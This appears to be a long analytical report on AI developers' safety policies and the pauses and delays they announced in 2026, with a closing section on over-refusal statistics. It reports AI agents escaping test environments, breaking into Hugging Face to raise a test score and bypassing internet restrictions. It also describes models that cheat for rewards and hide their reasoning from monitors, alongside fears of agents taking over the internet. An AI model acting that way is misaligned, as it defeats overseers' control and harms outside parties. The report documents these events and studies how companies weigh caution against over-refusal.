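The August report did indicate which way Anthropic was leaning. Axios quotes the company's statement that it had no current plans to release Model 2 externally, but the statement does not give a reason. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it never means to release, so readers cannot infer that it considered Model 2 too dangerous.

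### From a conditional pause to a comparison

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under this rule, Anthropic had to hold back a model that crossed a threshold until its safeguards were adequate, whatever the benefits of releasing it.

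Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite, replaced that approach on 24 February 2026. The company now publishes its own plans alongside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.0 also introduced the Risk Reports, which compare risks and benefits.

Unlike the old policy, which considered only insufficient caution, the new one considers both errors. But a new comparison in each report can be harder to predict than a fixed rule. A fixed rule can even reveal a weighting of the two errors, as the standard for drug trials did for Montazerhodjat and Lo. Readers of the 2023 policy could at least ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were ready. Under version 3, they have to guess how Anthropic will weigh benefits it has not measured against risks it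 describes mostly in words.

Thresholds still matter, and Anthropic has revised them too. One of them concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In April, Anthropic would have considered the threshold met if it observed or expected a doubling in the rate of progress compared with what it would expect without AI's help, provided that automation had plausibly caused much of the increase and the trend "could" lead to more acceleration. By July, progress also had to be twice as fast as the quickest sustained period that Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much, and further acceleration had to seem "likely". (To double the rate means to make two years' progress in one. If a normal year made AI nine times better by some measure, a doubled year would make it 81 times better.)

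Both changes made the threshold harder to reach. In May, the company also narrowed the threshold for new biological weapons. To reach it, a model now has to replace scarce human experts, while before it only had to give "significant" help to groups with moderate resources. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind. Mowshowitz thinks it describes the main route to such a weapon but worries about other routes. A developer can change how cautious it is by moving a threshold, without announcing any change in its values or its estimate of the risk.

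Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had already met the stricter research threshold. It based this judgement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was not certain of this. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. The investor document gives a public judgement about the near future, which is routine for central banks but rare in safety frameworks.

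### What should a company do about its rivals?

Anthropic's reason for giving up the unconditional commitment is a collective-action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies went ahead, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The world could then be less safe than if Anthropic had continued. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

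The argument for continuing depends most on how rivals would react. If they would move at the same speed whatever Anthropic did, a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. But if they are partly copying its models or racing to catch up, a pause would slow them too. In its caveat about acceleration, Anthropic concedes that it has some influence of this kind, but it has not said how much.

The policy turns the argument into commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold.

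- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment ends if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
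- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. (This one is not limited to highly capable models.)

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. The company remains free to pause in that case. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover, but an outsider cannot predict from this whether it would.

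In that situation, Anthropic would probably appeal to marginal risk, the risk its system adds to that from systems already available. The idea is sensible, but every developer can use it at once. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker could use another, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the five models together make the attack possible. Each model's marginal benefit is also small, because customers can switch too. A company that counts only its marginal harm should therefore count only its marginal benefit. Anthropic did this in February, when it focused on benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole.

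The policy sets conditions on using this argument. If Anthropic judges the risk across the industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare itself with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Readers could then see when competition had influenced the decision, but the rules do not limit how much influence it can have.

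Critics objected more to the change itself than to the reasoning behind it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The 2023 policy let Anthropic take rivals into account, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. People who read it had little reason to expect ordinary competition to end the commitment. Anthropic may be right that it could not keep the promise alone, but that is also a reason to have made a narrower promise.

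The rewrite also shows why it matters to publish a weighting separately. Anthropic attributes the change to other companies' behaviour, not to a change in how bad it considers a catastrophe. Sceptics can answer that the company now minds delay more than it used to. Readers cannot tell from the texts which explanation is right, because neither version states how bad Anthropic considers a catastrophe relative to delay.

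### What other developers say

In an early commitment that favoured caution, OpenAI promised in its *Charter* (2018) to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. The Charter gave no figure for the risks that would justify this step.

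A clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) points the other way. It says OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This is a conditional lean, since outsiders can see from it which way OpenAI might move if a particular event occurs. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concentrates on procedure. The company now uses safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, and reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff and again before release.

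Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It presents many of these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others do the same. Anthropic later made a similar argument. When Google DeepMind introduced the framework in 2024, it acknowledged that strict security could slow innovation and make AI less accessible, but it did not estimate how large these effects would be.

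Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) says that the company will not release a model that reaches its "high" risk level and will stop developing one that reaches "critical". The definition of critical includes marginal risk, because a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to qualify. If attackers could cause the same catastrophe with existing tools, the model would not count as critical.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is more direct about the possibility of excess caution. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets some numerical limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about weapons. But it adds that the benefits of a release may outweigh a risk that a test has identified. Its example is a model that could help with cyberattacks but would help defenders more. That is the same comparison that Anthropic faced with Mythos Preview. xAI does not say how much more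 the model would have to help defenders.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sorts models into three zones: green models can go ahead with routine precautions, yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled access, and red models require a halt to development or deployment. It specifies the response to each level of risk, but does not include the laboratory's view of what would be lost if a halt proved unnecessary.

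| Developer | Passage | Type of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its work to date passes a societal cost-benefit test | Assessed balance, for the company as a whole |
| Anthropic | Misalignment risk is low rather than very low | None, because it covers only one error |
| Anthropic, quoted by Axios | No current plans to release Model 2 | Lean |
| OpenAI | Requirements may loosen if a rival releases a high-risk system | Conditional lean |
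| Google DeepMind | Adoption of safeguards may depend on other developers | Conditional lean |
| Meta | Development stops at "critical" risk | None, a fixed rule |
| xAI | Benefits may outweigh a risk found in a test | None, though it recognises both errors |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A model in the red zone calls for a halt | None, a fixed rule |

### Can outsiders predict decisions from the frameworks?

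*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practice from all twelve frameworks would still reach only 52 percent. The paper also found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do.

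The researchers graded documents, not conduct, so the low scores do not mean that the companies are equally careless in practice. The grading also predates Anthropic's rewrite. All four areas concern risk management, so a company could probably score high without mentioning what other people lose because of its caution. The 52 percent is more informative than any company's own score, because it shows that the industry could improve a good deal by copying what some of its members already do, but would still leave nearly half of the standard unmet.

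Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough, so it recommends that developers give a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The Fed's committee left trigger figures out of its 1983 instructions for a similar reason.

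Experienced readers allow for this. Mowshowitz says he takes the frameworks seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model is obviously dangerous but crosses no threshold, he expects the company to act as though it had. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, which its policy did not require, fits the second prediction. To forecast a decision, outsiders therefore need to know what the company considers dangerous and how much it minds being wrong, and the frameworks mostly leave this out.

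## Have AI companies' release decisions become more cautious?

AI companies delayed, limited or paused their work more often in 2026 than in earlier years. Most of these decisions came soon after new evidence that the models were dangerous, and there is little sign that any company had started giving the same harm more weight than before. Some testing periods have also become much shorter, which suggests less caution.

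### From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that could continue a text in fluent English. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost little by waiting nine months, since it sold no products at the time. After August, the delay also achieved little, because two researchers from Brown University had published a replica of the full model that month.

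OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as more than six months of safety work. No rival was selling a comparable model, so waiting carried little commercial risk. The public was also using GPT-4 before its official release, through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been running on it since February.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, down from months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automated tests may make checking for known dangers more efficient, but they cannot find an ability that nobody thought to test for.

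Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had against theft of the model's weights and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons, though it had not concluded that it had. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Google was in a similar position that spring. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Google responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. Both companies still made their models available to the public.

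### Mythos, Fable and Model 2

Anthropic gave up more when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because most customers had to go without the model for nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. After that, the burden of caution fell mainly on users whose harmless requests set off the safeguards.

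Anthropic may have given up nothing when it decided in August not to release Model 2, since it says it never meant to sell the model. Axios reports that Model 2 was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks, though the jump was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 to write code and generate data, so the company was still getting much of the benefit, and keeping the model from customers did not slow the development of its successors.

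### The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' statement

In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. The models were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

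Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

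The signers were a small, self-selected minority. They made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff, according to a tally quoted by Mowshowitz that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. Some signers may have feared the consequences. A copy of the list from 28 July, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous.

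Insiders wrote in the statement that AI research could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. But the statement doesn't show how much worse they considered a catastrophe than a long delay. Someone who considers it ten times as bad could sign, as could someone who considers it 10,000 times as bad. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed while saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary.

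Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could easily wipe out humanity, objected that "emerging risks" could mean either recent break-ins or human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and justified, because it let more people sign. The Fed's committee found vague wording useful for the same reason.

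### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and error. The company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own framework. Altman also said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

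Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, even though it had just raised its rating of the risk. Axios called this a reversal, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. But OpenAI may simply have had worse news about its models.

In September, OpenAI decided that Astra had in fact reached the critical level, and announced it would soon release the model broadly. At first, it limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, and it warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Around the same time, Anthropic eased the safeguards on Fable and Mythos after customers complained about refusals. It said the new safeguards would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biological questions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* notes that both companies were then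 preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI stopped work again on 20 September, this time pausing training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until 1 October. An AI agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face break-in were insufficient.

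OpenAI lost eleven days of work on its best models because of the pause, which also led to a longer-lasting restriction. In October, OpenAI said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

### Anthropic's delay in November

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, came closer to a balance-of-risks statement than Anthropic's Risk Reports do. He describes both errors, writing that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He gives two reasons for coming to think that companies must improve their models more slowly. Progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face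 incident had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

In the essay, Amodei assesses the balance of risks, explains what changed it, and leans towards slower development. He does not say how much benefit he would give up to avoid a given harm.

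Anthropic acted on the lean eleven weeks later. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

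Anthropic had made other sacrifices too. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees were moving from capabilities work to safety and security. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

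Several of these measures restrict what Anthropic does internally, unlike the Mythos restriction, which limited outsiders' access, and the handling of Model 2, which staff went on using. A few days earlier, replying to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Anthropic spokesperson had said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

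### How much did the six weeks cost?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

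Both could be right because they measure different things. A company that starts a training run six weeks late may release its next product weeks late and lose customers to a rival. But Anthropic did not stop its smaller-scale research, so much of the progress that leads to dangerous capabilities continued. Amodei expects that research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The relevant figure is closer to six weeks for customers and shareholders, but it may be closer to three days for someone who wants more time to prepare for dangerous AI.

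The 14-day wait got less attention but might matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic has so far promised only to try it.

The length of a delay is also a poor guide to how much caution it took. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay in late 2026 loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year before. OpenAI spent far longer on GPT-4, but lost less progress with each week.

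Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception as serious as a fake pause. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could settle the question by comparing the delay with the company's earlier plans.

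Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise in a newly listed company's shares can have many causes, and Parekh notes that the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. But if a delay raises a company's value, the delay is weak evidence that the company is sacrificing profit for safety.

### Could outsiders have predicted the decisions?

The published policies would have helped with only a few of them.

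| Decision | Relevant policy at the time | Could an outsider have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's Charter expected safety concerns to reduce what it published | The direction, but not which model or when |
| Months of testing for GPT-4, 2022–23 | No published capability thresholds or testing periods | No |
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic would treat a threshold as crossed if it could not rule this out | Yes, given the test results |
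| Mythos Preview for partners only, April 2026 | Anthropic's policy did not require it | No |
| Fable 5 with safeguards, June 2026 | No rule for how good the safeguards had to be | Not the timing |
| Model 2 not released, August 2026 | No rule that applied | No |
| OpenAI's partial pause, 18 August 2026 | At "critical", halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Partly, since OpenAI had not yet confirmed that level |
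| Limits on Astra, September 2026 | The same rule, in a document that OpenAI was rewriting | A restriction, but not a broad release so soon |
| OpenAI's pause from 20 September 2026 | Altman's promise to act if capabilities outran safety | The type of response, but not the date |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Delay required only under conditions about competitors | Not from the policy |

The most mechanical rule, which was in Anthropic's 2024 policy, gave the best prediction. Anyone who knew the policy and saw the test results for Claude Opus 4 could work out that Anthropic would apply the stronger safeguards. Anthropic has since dropped most rules of this kind.

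OpenAI's rule for critical models is also fairly mechanical, but OpenAI decides when it has specified adequate safeguards. A reader in August might have expected a long halt, but by September the company was preparing to release the model with limits. That could be a reasonable response to better safeguards, but nobody could have worked out the date from the framework.

The November delay went against what Anthropic had said about acting alone. Earlier in the year, it had argued that a pause by one company would change "who the front-runner is" but achieve little else, in a passage that Downes (2026) quotes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei described a close race, so the policy's promise to delay when Anthropic had a clear lead did not obviously apply. Even his September essay committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, hosting outside evaluators, and left limits on the speed of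 progress to cooperation between companies. Still, the essay made clear that he wanted slower progress, so its readers had better grounds for expecting a delay than readers of the policy did.

In early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an organisation for AI standards, called the companies' temporary changes of pace a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

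### Why did the companies become more careful?

A company may have become more cautious because it now gives more weight to avoiding harm, because it expects more harm than it used to, or because caution has become more attractive for commercial or political reasons.

OpenAI's pauses fit the second explanation best. Each followed a break-in, an escape or a worrying assessment of a model, and OpenAI resumed work after changing its safeguards. The September pause came after it learned that its earlier security upgrades had not worked. A company whose values had not changed would have done the same. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down in September were also about the danger, and so were the fears of the employees who spoke to Mills. The employees described models that cheat to earn rewards and hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

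The November delay looks more like a change in weighting, because Anthropic spoke of a higher standard and denied that it was responding to an incident, but a stronger model calls for a higher standard even if the company's values stay the same. Suppose Anthropic considers wrongly releasing today's model nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it. It would then release the model only if the probability of danger was below 10 percent. If the next model could do ten times as much damage and bring the same benefits, the ratio would be 90 to 1 and the cut-off would fall to about 1.1 percent. The company would require much better evidence of safety, even though it gave each unit of damage the same weight as before.

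An outsider could detect a change in a company's values only if the company treated the same model differently while the model's risks and benefits stayed the same. Anthropic's existing models come closest to such a case. If the company had become much more concerned about misuse, it should have tightened the restrictions on models it was already selling. Instead, it eased some restrictions in September, and Rojas found that it had withdrawn none of the models by 1 December. This is evidence against a large change in how Anthropic weighs risks and benefits, but it is not conclusive. The September filters may have been more accurate rather than more lenient, and the older models may have been safe enough to pass a stricter standard too.

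Anthropic's release of Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, also helps to interpret the Mythos decision. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, once it had new safeguards, which fits the view that attacks were likely but no worse than leaving flaws unrepaired. A company that thought attacks were unlikely but far worse might have waited longer, though it could also have released the model in June if it thought the safeguards were very good. Anthropic has not published the estimates that would show which view it held.

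Commercial pressure explains some of the timing. Anthropic declined to pause in August and eased its safeguards in September, while it was trying to attract investors and customers. It announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Karpf (2026) had already remarked in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares when it paused in August, so an upcoming sale does not always make a company less cautious.

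OpenAI faced other pressures. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including its head of safety systems, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Johnson also describes a broad backlash against AI among voters in the November midterm elections, and Democratic leaders had promised to make regulation a priority. A company that expects new laws can gain from showing restraint first, especially if it wants to influence them.

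This explanation is too broad. Commercial or political motives can account for a pause, which can please staff and regulators, or a release, which can please customers and investors. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice. To tell whether a company acted on principle or under pressure, outsiders would need to see a decision that hurt it badly and that no important audience rewarded. None of the 2026 cases clearly meets both conditions.

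Amodei's September essay suggests a fourth explanation, that waiting has become more useful. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly. When a company expects to learn more from a delay, the arithmetic of waiting justifies a longer one, even if the danger and the weight the company gives it have not changed. This could account for part of the November decision, since Anthropic moved staff to safety work at the same time. It explains the Mythos restriction less well, because Anthropic mainly needed time to build safeguards and let defenders repair their software.

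January 2027 should provide a better test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If Anthropic does so after rivals release stronger models and its own share price falls, commercial pressure would be a poor explanation for the extension. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will learn little unless it publishes the standard it set in November and evidence that the standard has been met.

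## Where do AI companies already count both errors?

AI companies measure both errors when they decide which requests their models should refuse. A model shows insufficient caution when it answers a harmful request and excess caution, which AI researchers call over-refusal, when it refuses a harmless one. Developers also run misuse filters, separate programs that scan conversations and can block an answer, and these make the same two errors. A developer can put thousands of test requests to a model or filter and count how often each error occurs.

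Researchers began to measure over-refusal because early chatbots refused questions that only sounded dangerous. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of the safe questions outright. A year later, the much larger OR-Bench showed that models that refused a larger share of toxic requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that filters called Constitutional Classifiers had cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's restrictions from 86 to 4.4 percent, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The models in these tests are now out of date, but developers still report the two errors side by side.

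AI companies have to measure both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones, because either rate means little without the other. A model that refused everything would have a perfect safety score. OpenAI warns that some of the high safety scores of GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

### Recent error rates

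OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both rates for questions about biology, where answering the worst requests could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI tested the model on invented requests that it had kept out of training, requests from its own adversarial testers, and real user requests. It ran these tests without the filters that are added when people use the model.

The card also includes results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested Astra with safeguards switched on. Its test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts written by specialists with doctoral-level expertise. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the prompts fall into three groups: topics that models should not help with, topics for verified researchers only, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. An answer counts as a refusal if the system blocks it or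 if a jury of AI models classifies it as avoiding the question.

| Error | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer to a severe request (OpenAI) | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe answer to a request with both good and bad uses (OpenAI) | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Refusal of a harmless request (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Answer to a request that SecureBio would refuse | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Refusal of a request that SecureBio considers harmless | 1.0% | 4.7% |

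In both tests, Astra gives fewer dangerous answers than its predecessor but refuses more harmless questions. The error rates differ between the tests because OpenAI and SecureBio use different prompts and different standards for what a model should refuse. Neither test estimates how often errors happen in ordinary use, because the testers deliberately choose difficult cases.

Anthropic reports a similar tradeoff for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

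A model's over-refusal rate can understate how often the product refuses requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on subjects such as its usage policy and users' wellbeing. But separate filters for biology and cybersecurity blocked far more requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100 percent on questions in those two fields. In a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent. Users often still got an answer because the system passed blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a mistaken block did less harm than an outright refusal would have.

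### What a stricter filter implies

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its present filter catches 80 of the harmful ones and blocks 1,000 harmless ones by mistake. A stricter setting would catch 10 more harmful requests and block about 2,000 more harmless ones. Let *a* be the loss from answering a harmful request and *b* the loss from refusing a harmless one. The stricter setting is worthwhile if

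10*a* ≥ 2,000*b*, or *a* ≥ 200*b*.

A company that adopts the filter therefore acts as though answering one harmful request is at least as bad as refusing 200 harmless ones. This follows from applying the earlier cut-off rule to the 2,010 extra requests that the filter blocks. About 0.5 percent of them are harmful, which matches the cut-off of 1 in 201 for a weighting of 200 to 1.

The totals give a much lower figure. With the stricter setting, the filter blocks 3,000 harmless requests and 90 harmful ones, or about 33 harmless requests for each harmful one. It caught most of the harmful requests while blocking relatively few harmless ones, and only the last step shows how many harmless requests the company was willing to block to stop one more harmful one.

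If the company rejects an even stricter setting that would catch 5 more harmful requests and block 5,000 more harmless ones, it considers a harmful answer less than 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. An outsider who saw both choices would know that the weighting lies between 200 and 1,000. A company that tries many settings could narrow the range within weeks, whereas economists needed decades of interest-rate decisions to estimate lambda.

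Astra's rates allow a rough version of this calculation. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, it gives 5.5 fewer unsafe answers per 100 severe requests and refuses 1.1 more per 100 harmless ones. If one biology request in 1,000 were severe, Astra would give 55 fewer unsafe answers per million requests and refuse about 11,000 additional harmless ones, again a ratio of 200 to 1. If only one in 10,000 were severe, the ratio would be about 2,000 to 1. Readers therefore need to know how common harmful requests are to infer anything about the company's values.

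Even with that number, the inference would be weak, because Astra is a new model, not the old one with a stricter setting. Better training can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI says this happened on its general safety tests, where Astra handled harmful requests more safely and helped more often with legitimate ones. Such an improvement doesn't show how OpenAI weighs one error against the other, since any company would accept it.

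The two losses are also hard to define. A student whose question is refused may only have to rephrase it, while a vaccine researcher may lose a day's work. Few harmful requests lead to an attack, and OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. One answer that gets past the filter may therefore do little harm, while a weakness that lets the same person through every time could do a great deal. Judging a filter only by its error rate would treat these two cases alike.

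### Different limits for different users

OpenAI can make Astra more cautious for accounts that look risky, so that it refuses many biology and cybersecurity requests it would normally answer. This doesn't require OpenAI to change how it weighs wrongly refusing a request against wrongly answering one. The same question is more likely to be dangerous when it comes from someone who has repeatedly asked for prohibited help, so a company with a fixed cut-off for risk would refuse that person.

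OpenAI restricts Astra less for verified users. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of test tasks that involved showing that a software flaw could be exploited, which defenders do to decide what to repair first. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92 percent. The gap gives some idea of how much help the standard safeguards withhold from legitimate security workers who have not been vetted.

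The weighting of the two errors probably changes for teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced stricter principles for users under 18, and the company now applies tighter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges. An answer about extreme dieting could do more damage to a teenager than to an adult, which justifies refusing at a lower probability of harm, even if the teenager is no more likely to have bad intentions.

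### What the companies have written about over-caution

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents about how their models should behave, and both treat refusal as potentially harmful. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic writes that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of excessive caution are "just as real to us" as those of harm or dishonesty.

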